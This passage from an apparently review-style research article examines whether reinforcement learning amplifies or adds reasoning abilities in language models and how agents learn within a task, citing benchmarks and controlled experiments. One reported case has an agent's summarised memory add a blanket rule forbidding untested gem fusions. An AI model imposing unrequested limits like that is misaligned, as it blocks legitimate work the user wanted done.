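That GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, for a total of 90,000 episodes. The rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but 208 bits were enough to store the result. Fine-tuning 13 parameters on written solutions reached only 83%. The model didn't write those solutions, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward alone made the difference.

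Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training changed only its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tests were in mathematics, so nobody yet knows whether a coding agent could improve as much by training so few parameters.

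Ordinary reinforcement learning can change every weight, but it leaves many unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of each model's weights stayed the same to within 0.00001, with 86% unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread across nearly all the weight matrices and, unlike LoRA updates, could not be reduced to a few directions.

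Much of this effect comes from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of weights have a non-zero gradient at each step. But models usually run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which drops any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical training step moves the weight by about 0.000003. If the training software keeps a more precise copy of the weight, the BF16 value changes after about 26 steps in the same direction. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured the effect on a 30-billion-parameter model in five training settings and also attributes it to the conversion between formats.

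Reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does, even when the measure is adapted to BF16 rounding. Using such a measure, *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, and typically 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the data, since a model that trains on text close to what it already writes needs less adjustment. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, without reinforcement learning, left 91% of its weights unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky point to the smaller steps reinforcement learning needs to stay stable. The share of unchanged weights also falls as training continues, according to *Sparsity Curse* (2026).

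The share of weights that training changes is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model kept 68.5% of its weights unchanged, but about 2.2 billion did change, which leaves ample room for a new algorithm. The experiment with 13 numbers is stronger evidence that a small amount of stored information can be enough.

### Small updates and amplification

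The update should be small if reinforcement learning mainly makes existing behaviour more frequent. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forwards or backwards, with the method chosen at random. The puzzles came in two types, each suited to one of the methods. There are four ways to assign a method to each type, so specifying the right assignment takes only 2 bits. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on harder puzzles to at least 95%, mostly by teaching it which method to use. Models that knew only one method levelled off at 50–60%.

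Even a small update could create behaviour that the base model never shows. Suppose a model can count how often each repair has worked and pick the largest number from a list, but never uses its counts when it chooses a repair. Connecting the two abilities might take few bits, and the model would then learn from its results in a way it could not before. A large update, however, may store nothing more useful than the wording of its training examples.

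Researchers therefore cannot tell from the size of an update whether training amplified an existing ability or created a new one. They need to compare what the model can do before and after training, for instance over many attempts at the same task. To study inner learning, they could train only a few dozen parameters on multi-turn tasks with hidden variables and measure the gain from experience, G_k, on new kinds of task. If G_k rose almost as much as with full training, then training would need to add very little information for agents to learn within a task, even if the resulting behaviour was new.

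## Whether reinforcement learning amplifies old abilities or adds new ones

Reinforcement learning amplifies an ability when it makes the model do something more often that the base model already does, and adds an ability when the trained model can do something the base model could not. Researchers usually try to distinguish the two by giving the base and trained models many attempts at the same problems. If the base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it arguably had the ability already, and training only made it more reliable.

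### Base models catch up when they get many attempts

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Take a benchmark of two problems. The base model solves each with probability 0.1, while the trained model solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. With one attempt, the trained model leads by 0.45 to 0.10. The base model overtakes it at seven attempts and reaches 0.999 at 64, but the trained model can't exceed 0.5.

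In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points when each had 128 attempts per problem. In a separate training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

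Part of the reason is that trained models give less varied answers. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed lower. The test can also detect new abilities. A model trained to imitate the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its own base model however many attempts both had.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers itself. They used *perplexity*,

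perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log P(token t | the text before it)),

where T is the number of tokens and a low value means that the model expects the text. On two competition problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the base model's own range, so they looked typical of the base model.

But a few decisive tokens can have little effect on the average. If the base model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If it gives five of those tokens a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity rises only to 1.15, although the whole answer is about 600 trillion times less likely. Perplexity could therefore easily fail to show that training had taught an agent to run one unusual test at the right moment.

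### What changes inside a model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, reached a similar result on a small scale. They took 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterward, and sampled the base model 64 times on each. On average, 23.5% of its attempts were right. It solved 78% of the problems within eight attempts and all 29 within 64.

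In a second small model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to track the same internal features from the base model to the end of training. Many of the features that grew most responded to layout, such as paragraph breaks and the marks around formulas. The reward required both a right answer and a particular format, and most of the measured improvement was in presentation. Short training raised the share of answers that met both conditions from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share of right answers in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. When the researchers added the strengthened features to the base model's activations without training it, 19.2% of its answers met both conditions.

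Training for 2,000 more steps had a larger effect. The model then got 40.8% of answers right, counting any format, compared with 30.0% for the base model. Du and colleagues describe this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems, so the gain would be 13 problems, some of which could be due to chance.

They also tested how much a better prompt could improve the base model. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised its score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the trained model's 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. The examples therefore produced nearly all of the improvement that training did on the easier problems, but only about a third of it on the harder ones.

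### What pass@k can't show

With enough attempts, a model can find a right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. The base model used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of 25 school-level problems and five of six AIME problems, so luck was not the main explanation. Luck is less of a concern in programming, where a guess is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests.

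Luck is a more serious problem when a task has a hidden variable. In the earlier booking example, an agent that guesses how the tool numbers the days succeeds half the time, but it succeeds at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. An agent that has learned to test the numbering first succeeds every time. The two agents score almost the same at k = 8, so training would appear to have added nothing, even if the base model never learned anything during a run. With 20 such facts in one task, a guesser would need about a million attempts on average to succeed once, so the difference would be obvious.

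The choice of k also matters. Yue and colleagues point out that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so the test makes sense only when k is a practical number of attempts. But a base model that fails 256 times may still succeed on the next attempt.

### New combinations of old skills

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know what the model learned before reinforcement learning. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models predict what certain functions do to a string of characters. The functions had meaningless names, so pretraining could not have taught the models what each function did. The models first learned individual functions, such as f and g, without seeing them combined. Reinforcement learning could then teach them to work out f(g(x)), and the skill carried over to new settings. According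 to the accompanying post, this happens if the reinforcement-learning tasks require composition.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found something similar in Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and used tree shapes they had not seen. The models mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Pass@k records only whether an answer is right, so it would not reveal these changes.

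Models trained on separate skills cannot always combine them. In the mathematics experiments of *OMEGA* (2025), models often solved more than 69% of problems that needed a single trained skill but usually failed on problems that needed two of those skills together. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results for programs that simulate moving objects. After training on 6,000 single-skill tasks, success on unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, rose from almost zero to 60–70%. The paper's explanation is that a programmer can merge two pieces of simulation code without inventing a new strategy. In both papers, success stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively new kind of solution.

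In the arithmetic experiments in *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge. Their model also did not learn to compose without examples of composition, which they consider in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Reinforcement learning did improve methods the model already knew, but only when the problems were harder than those in the earlier fine-tuning.

### Tasks at the edge of a model's ability

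The difficulty of the training problems may explain much of the disagreement. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models of 100 million parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. The pretraining data was 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations each. They then applied reinforcement learning with 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

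On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The base model already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had little room to rise. On longer problems, pass@128 improved by up to 42% when the model trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved but often failed. Training on much easier or harder problems did not have this effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Yue and colleagues tested models on material that pretraining had covered well, whereas the experiments on composition used material that pretraining had hardly covered.

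A second experiment changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, but kept the arithmetic the same. The reinforcement learning data contained both settings equally. The skill did not transfer to the second setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from that setting had only two.

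### Having the parts but never the whole

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, turns these findings into a general account. It depends on two measurements of the base model: how often it produces complete solutions, and how reliably it carries out each part when someone tells it what to do. They define three regimes:

- *Amplification*: the model has the parts and already produces some complete solutions, so reinforcement learning can make these more frequent.
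- *Composition-limited*: the model has the parts but rarely or never puts them together. It may learn to, if it succeeds often enough during training to earn reward.
- *Acquisition-limited*: the model lacks some of the parts and probably needs other training first.

To test this, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both kinds. All three models then received the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded before and after this training.

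| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Moving, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| Both, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

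In the third row, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they were given a hundred combined examples. Pass@64 for Qwen2.5 then rose from 7.3% to 32.2%, so training did more than make the model's usual successes more reliable.

Gemma was the exception. Qu later found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems, with 64 attempts at each problem. If it solved each of the six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, there is about a 64% chance that all 9,600 attempts on the test problems would fail. A model can therefore have a pass@64 of zero and still succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

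The second row raises doubts about measuring the parts separately. These models failed almost every time when asked only to add, but they sometimes added correctly within a longer solution. Qu accepts that the experiment doesn't show that measuring the parts improves predictions beyond counting complete solutions. The experiment also used only small models and one artificial task.

### Habits that make improvement possible

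Some of the useful abilities a model has before training are general habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before training, Qwen already showed more of four behaviours: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

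To test whether these behaviours caused the difference, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on solutions that displayed them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. Solutions with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones if they showed the same search behaviours. Filler text of the same length did not help, and Llama's score stayed at about 30–35%.

When Llama had seen all four behaviours, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking but reduced the other two. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments on its results, such as that one was too high, and simply tried one calculation after another. Counting such comments would then underestimate how much the model checks its results.

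### The parts of inner learning

In the library that reads its settings in reverse order, an agent has to notice that its edit had the opposite effect, guess the reason, change another setting to check, and give up its first assumption about the order. The evidence on these parts is uneven, and some of it comes from models that had already had further training after pretraining:

| Part | Sign that models can do it | Known weakness |
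|---|---|---|
| Noticing a failure | Qwen-2.5-3B often checks its work before reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B rarely does |
| Forming a hypothesis | Pretraining text connects many errors with their usual causes | Misleading names can keep a model from considering alternatives |
| Choosing an informative action | GPT-4 explored reliably with one elaborate prompt | With most other prompts, it often abandoned the best arm |
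| Revising a belief | Llama 3 70B calculates prediction errors internally | Gandhi and colleagues found little backtracking even in Llama-3.1-70B |

Agents seem weakest at choosing informative actions, as they were in the tests that scored evidence collection and inference separately. An error message makes a failure easy to notice, but the agent still has to decide what to try next.

Qu's results suggest that it matters even more whether base models ever go through the complete sequence. These models do at least complete simple versions of it. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues inserted errors, the untrained model recovered in some runs and training made recovery more frequent, which looks like amplification. Golubev and colleagues' coding model also solved some problems before any training on the task. But an agent can recover from an error by using a repair it already knows, so these successes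 need not involve any learning within the task.

A model can be in different regimes on short and long tasks. Suppose that it completes one round of testing and revising with probability 0.3, and that rounds are independent:

| Rounds needed | Success per rollout | At least one success in eight rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 94% |
| 2 | 9% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 6% |

Reinforcement learning has many successes to amplify on tasks with one round, but most groups of rollouts on four-round tasks contain none. If training on the shorter tasks raises the success rate of a single round to 80%, the model will complete four rounds in 41% of its rollouts, about 50 times as often as before. Each update only reinforces something the model has just done, but the result is in practice a new ability. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that training works best on tasks at the edge of what a model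 can do, and suggests increasing the number of rounds gradually.

Qu also proposes a way to find the missing step. A researcher gives the model the first t steps of a known solution and calculates

H(t) − H(0),

where H(t) is the chance that the model completes the rest. In the library example, the researcher could hand over just after the test that reveals the reversed order. If the agent then succeeded in 80% of runs, but in only 5% when it started alone, it would be able to draw the right conclusion but would rarely run the test that leads to it.

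### How far this carries over to agents

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and artificial puzzles, where models receive no new information while they work. Yue and colleagues suggest the lack of interaction with an environment may be one reason training produced no new reasoning in their tests. If so, agentic training could add more than their results imply.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks transfers to individual skills better than the reverse. It predicts the same for agents that use tools, because the result of one call often determines the next. If this is right, developers should train agents on complete workflows, not only on single calls.

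Measuring pass@k for agents also takes a lot of compute. Luo and colleagues' coding model reached 33,000 tokens per attempt, and at that length 256 attempts at one task take more than 8 million tokens.

ORBIT's results on Mastermind roughly parallel the experiments on composition, but in an agentic setting. Training across episodes helped the model combine feedback from several games, while single-episode training did not. To tell whether this ability was new, researchers would need to know how often the base model already combined guesses from different games over many independent trials.

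## Tests that separate learning in context from recalling a known strategy

ORBIT's unseen games and the bandit studies only partly separate learning from retrieval, because pretraining text contains plenty of advice on Mastermind and slot machines. Researchers can separate the two better by inventing tasks that no text describes, or by interfering with an agent's experience and measuring how its score changes.

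### What learning predicts and retrieval does not

| Change to the test | An agent that learns within the task | An agent that retrieves a strategy |
|---|---|---|
| The rules contradict common knowledge | Starts badly and improves | Starts badly and stays there |
| The feedback is false | Gets worse, because it follows the feedback | Performs as before |
| The agent loses its history between attempts | Stops improving from one attempt to the next | Performs as before |
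| Names and layouts change but the rules stay | Keeps most of its improvement | Had no improvement to keep |

In the bandit with payouts of 0.8 and 0.2, the Bayes-optimal player wins 79% of the time on the tenth pull when it sees the true results. If an experimenter reverses every result it sees, it settles on the poorer arm and actually wins 21% of the time. If the results it sees are random, it wins 50% of the time. A player who always pulls the same arm wins 50% of the time on average in all three cases.

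An agent that does learn within the task can still fail these tests, because false feedback should have little effect on an agent with better evidence. For example, an agent might read its own program, be 95% sure that it is right, and then see a failing score. If the agent believes that scores are correct 90% of the time, the odds that the program is right fall from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1, so it should keep the program.

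A short test can also miss learning when an agent has strong expectations. Suppose each observation is nine times as likely under a strange rule as under the usual one. An agent that starts by giving the strange rule a probability of 1 in 20 will put it at 81% after two observations. If it starts at 1 in 10,000, it reaches only 40% after four observations and 86% after five.

### Games with rules that contradict common sense

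*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games whose hidden rules are new or contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player win promotion and working hard does not. The agent receives a goal and a list of possible actions, sees a text response to each action, and gets a score at the end of each episode. It plays five episodes of each game, except for the five hardest games, which it plays for ten episodes each.

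The researchers scaled all scores so that 100 is the best score known or estimated to be possible. Their *learning gain* is the average score in the last few episodes minus the average in the first few. They tested eleven models in OpenCode, an open-source program for running coding agents, and all of them improved. Qwen 3.8 Max gained 25.2 points, GPT-6 Astra 23.8 and Claude Opus 5.5 23.0, while GPT-5 Mini gained the least, at 9.2. Opus 5.5 had the highest average score.

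In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied what it could carry from one episode to the next. The table shows the learning gains.

| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| The full record | +16.9 | +11.4 | +5.9 |
| Written reflections (Reflexion) | +14.8 | +11.6 | +3.6 |
| General lessons (ReasoningBank) | +8.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 |
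| A rewritten prompt and helper program (EvoTest) | +1.8 | +9.4 | +7.4 |
| Workflows from successful episodes (AWM) | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.9 |

Without history, the gains disappeared, as expected if they came from learning. An agent without memory also can't get systematically worse over a series, so the −5.1 for Opus 5 must come from chance or from harder instances late in a series. Differences of a few points in this table therefore mean little.

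An agent's best score is a poorer measure of learning than its learning gain, because luck can raise the best score. Without memory, Opus 5 averaged 36.6 over all episodes, but its best episodes averaged 53.4.

The results do not settle whether raw records are better than summaries. The full record gave the largest gain for Kimi K3, but three methods were within a point of each other for Opus 5, and EvoTest did best for GPT-5 Mini. The interaction logs include an example of a summary going wrong. In a game about combining gems, an agent using EvoTest tried to fuse jade with opal and failed. Its later prompt included an instruction never to attempt any fusion of that level or the next, which ruled out combinations it had not tested. Li and colleagues caution that this case doesn't prove that summarising caused the overall differences.

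### The same rules in a new setting

Half of the games change their characters, objects or layouts between episodes but keep their rules. Li and colleagues compared these with control versions that repeated the same instance for ten episodes. The table shows the average points agents gained per episode.

| Model | Same instance | Changing instances | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 | 86% |
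| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 | 46% |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the instance stayed the same, but less than half as fast when the instance changed, so much of what it learned was probably about the particular instance. Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster when the instance changed than when it stayed the same.

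In one of these games, the player serves dishes to a king with hidden tastes. GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of five episodes, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Opus 5 compared the accepted and rejected dishes, worked out a rule with five features and applied it to new menus. The rule could not have come from pretraining, because the king's tastes exist only in this game.

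### The human comparison

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The best player of each game scored 84.3 on average, compared with 80.1 for Opus 5.5. But Li and colleagues picked a different best player for each game, using the same score they then reported. The average participant scored 43.6, lower than every model in OpenCode except GPT-5 Mini, and had a learning gain of 10.4.

The three best human players of each game also repeated themselves less than the agents did. After a worse episode, they set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents, though the human figure comes from only 39 cases. The agent figures include runs without memory, in which the agent had no record of what it had already tried, so they probably overstate how repetitive agents with memory are.

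### Learning from bare scores

Removing an agent's history removes its old commands as well as the feedback on them. An agent might improve because its earlier attempts remind it which commands work, or because they prompt it to try something else. A condition with false feedback would test this, but *Learn2Play Bench* does not include one. Other researchers have run such tests, mostly with scores or right-or-wrong marks instead of informative text.

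In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), Monea, Bosselut and colleagues had models sort short queries into as many as 150 categories. After each guess, the model received feedback on whether it was right, but never the correct category. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on banking questions rose from 6.2% to 72.2% over thousands of queries. The researchers then replaced the category names with meaningless labels such as "label5", so the model could not rely on what the names meant. With 150 categories, a Llama model still improved from 0.8% to 27.6%. Models hardly improved when the feedback was missing or reversed.

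In the methods that worked best, however, the software did part of this learning by keeping only the correct guesses in the context. The model could then succeed by imitating whatever it saw. The simplest method, which kept every guess in the context, did not learn. A version that showed the model a random selection of past guesses learned somewhat, even when the selection included mistakes marked as wrong. The models thus made some use of the marks, but Monea and colleagues concluded that the models learned little from their errors.

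*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that reinforcement learning emerges in language models while their weights stay fixed. The prompt contains every earlier attempt and its numerical score. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24. It solved 90% of the problems at least once within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when the attempts were independent. But GPT-4.1 produced the scores by rating its own steps, so it received no new information from outside. The prompt also told it to try something different on every other attempt, which would raise the chance of at least one success even without learning.

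Song and colleagues report that performance dropped when they set all scores to zero, and also when they removed the scores and asked the model only for different answers. Neither control isolates the value of correct scores. Zero scores mark every attempt as a failure, and the version without scores also left out the instruction to build on the best attempt.

Their best evidence comes from a task whose answers the model could not have memorised. The model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, and the score measured how much of the real abstract's wording it reproduced. It kept improving over 200 attempts, while independent attempts soon levelled off, as we would expect if it were learning from its scores. But a longer text can reproduce more of the wording by chance, so the experiment needs a control with random scores and a fixed length.

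*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gave models feedback based on a majority vote among their own answers to similar questions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 7.9% to 18.8%, but gains tended to shrink as the context grew. Here too, the feedback came from the model itself, so the improvement is better evidence that extra computation helps than that the model learned from experience.

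### Flipping the rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran the missing controls in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* Their models wrote short programs or carried out science experiments in a text simulation called ScienceWorld, with earlier attempts in the prompt. These attempts appeared with their true scores, flipped scores (a program that passed 80% of its tests appeared to pass 20%), random scores or no scores.

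Over repeated attempts, Qwen-3.5-9B did better in all four groups than it did without any earlier attempts, and the groups' curves were almost the same. Flipped scores lowered the model's performance slightly on the two programming benchmarks, so the scores affected its output, but it stayed well above the version without history.

The researchers then gave six models the same five attempts at each of 60 programming problems and changed only the scores. They called a result reward-sensitive if the model did better with true scores than with flipped scores, with random scores and with no history. This happened in 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In another 133, the model did better with true scores than with no history, but at least one kind of false score worked as well or better. In the remaining 213, showing the attempts brought no improvement.

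The 14 cases are weaker evidence against learning than they seem. True scores beat having no history in 147 cases. If the scores had no effect and no two groups ever tied, true scores would be the best of the three in about a third of these, or 49. The much lower count of 14 suggests that ties were common, probably because the model solved many problems equally well whatever scores it was given. Kwon and colleagues count a tie as insensitive, so problems too easy to reveal an effect are counted as evidence against one.

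They also measured how much showing the model an earlier attempt raises the probability that it will write the same program again. Showing the lowest-scoring attempt raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 0.416. Adding a score shifted this figure by at most 0.058, about 14% as much, but true and flipped scores shifted it in opposite directions, leaving a gap of 0.114 between them. The model reproduced the highest-scoring attempt in 1.1% of answers without history, 1.8% when it saw the attempt, 3.0% when it also saw the true high score and 1.6% when that score was flipped. Adding the true score therefore raised the rate more than showing the attempt alone did. Putting the attempt last had the largest effect, raising the rate to 13.2%.

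Kwon and colleagues report that scrambled attempts work about as well as intact ones, and conclude that models mainly imitate what is in their context. The evidence is convincing for the programming problems, where using attempts at a different problem halved the score but scrambling the right ones did not lower it. It is less convincing for ScienceWorld, where the average score was −42.2 with the agent's own history and −43.0 with attempts at a different task. The intact history had hardly helped there, so scrambling it could not lower the score much.

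### Do these results conflict?

Differences between the experiments could explain most of the disagreement. The programming problems in Kwon and colleagues' tests describe the function the model has to write, so the model has little to discover, whereas the games in *Learn2Play Bench* depend on rules that the agent can find out only by acting. The value of adapting is therefore large in the games and may be close to zero in the programming problems.

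The feedback differs just as much. The games return informative text, whereas Kwon and colleagues changed only the scores. In ScienceWorld, the text responses in the record stayed the same, so a model that relied on those responses would be right to ignore a contradictory score.

Model size may also matter. Kwon and colleagues tested open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and smaller commercial models, and note that models above 100 billion remain untested. Monea and colleagues found that larger models learned better from their own correct guesses. Both 2026 studies tested GPT-5 Mini. It learned a little from informative text in new games, where it had the smallest learning gain, but almost nothing from scores on standard programming problems, where it was reward-sensitive on two of 60.

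The two studies are therefore compatible, but if false scores leave much of the benefit of history intact, as Kwon and colleagues' results suggest, some of the gain in the games might also come from seeing old attempts rather than from the feedback on them. Researchers could test this by replacing the text responses in the record with responses from a game with different rules. An agent that learns from feedback should then do worse than one with no history, at least until it gets new responses that contradict the false ones.

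### How much the harness contributes

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar visual environments that an agent has to work out by acting in them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features, the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

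The 37-point difference shows how strongly success depends on how the software manages the model's record of its experience. It doesn't show progress over time, because the foundation published both scores on the same day. The better harness may preserve evidence that the model then learns from, or it may do some of the organising the model would otherwise have to do. The scores can't distinguish these explanations or show how much the model learned within each environment, which would require a run without useful feedback. Li and colleagues add that the results depend partly on vision, which is why they used text for their own games.

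The harness also affected learning gains in those games. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 22.2 points in Codex, OpenAI's own coding program, and 14.5 in OpenCode. Opus 5 gained 27.1 points in Anthropic's Claude Code and 21.3 in OpenCode. Changing instances halved GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of improvement in OpenCode but did not reduce it in Codex. A learning gain therefore reflects both the model and its harness, and two models are comparable only if they use the same harness.

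### Rules that change midway

An agent can pass all the tests so far and still be unable to give up a rule it has learned. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a grid game in which the agent must find the right key, open a door and lift a box. Only the blue key works for the first 20 episodes, after which the game switches to the green key without notice. A red key matches the colour of the door but never opens it.

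An agent that judges the blue key by its overall record would adapt far too slowly. After 20 successes and n failures, the key's success rate is 20/(20 + n), which stays above one half until the twentieth failure. An agent that allows for changing rules could start testing other keys after the first failure. The network that Botvinick's group trained in 2018 showed a mild form of this flexibility.

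EvoBelief is built around a language model with fixed weights, here Claude Haiku 4.5. Its software compares each result with a prediction. If they disagree, it proposes a rule and looks for further evidence, sometimes through a deliberate experiment. The agent can use a rule in planning only after independent tests have confirmed it, and must stop using it when enough new results contradict it. The comparison system has the same model but can't use learned rules. The table shows success rates in per cent before and after the switch.

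| Version of the game | Without learned rules | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and empty hands | 0 → 0 | 61.7 → 95.0 |
| Door needs a second push with empty hands | 1.7 → 0 | 78.3 → 81.7 |
| Control with fewer surprises | 48.3 → 50.0 | 83.3 → 78.3 |

EvoBelief recovered from the switch in all three versions. The rise from 61.7% to 95.0% is partly due to the system still experimenting in the early episodes. In new runs with all colour and room names exchanged, it solved 80.8% of episodes, compared with 7.1% for the system without learned rules, so its success didn't depend on familiar names. When Wang and colleagues switched off the deliberate experiments, performance fell to about the level of the system without learned rules.

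This is good evidence that the whole system learns, but weak evidence of a learning algorithm inside the model, because the developers wrote the procedure for deciding when to experiment, when to trust a rule and when to drop it, and the rules are stored outside the model. Testing the same model with only the raw record of its episodes would show how much of this it can do by itself.

### The missing before-and-after comparison

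None of these experiments shows what agentic reinforcement learning contributes. The commercial models in *Learn2Play Bench* differ in size, pretraining and much else, so differences in their results can't be attributed to one stage of training. A direct test would compare how much the same model learns in unfamiliar environments before and after agentic reinforcement learning. No published study appears to have done this with the controls described above.

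ORBIT comes close to separating learning in context from recall. It compared a base model with two trained versions on unseen games, but it trained them on short games instead of long agentic tasks and had no condition with false feedback. In another partial comparison, Chen and colleagues trained a separate thinker to infer unstated rules. The thinker raised the average score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and no agentic training by about 19 points, but raised the score of a version with agentic training by only about 8. The trained version may have needed less help because it had learned to use its failures. But it had also trained on two of the five test environments, so it may have memorized their rules instead.

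A full experiment would need new games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. Both versions of the model would play with their full history, with no history, and with false feedback in the record. The main result would be the change in the gain from experience,

Δ = (W_after − N_after) − (W_before − N_before),

where W is the average score in later episodes with history and N is the score without it. The invented results below show why the score alone is not enough.

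| Version of the model | Without history | With history | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| After training, possible result A | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| After training, possible result B | 40 | 65 | 25 |

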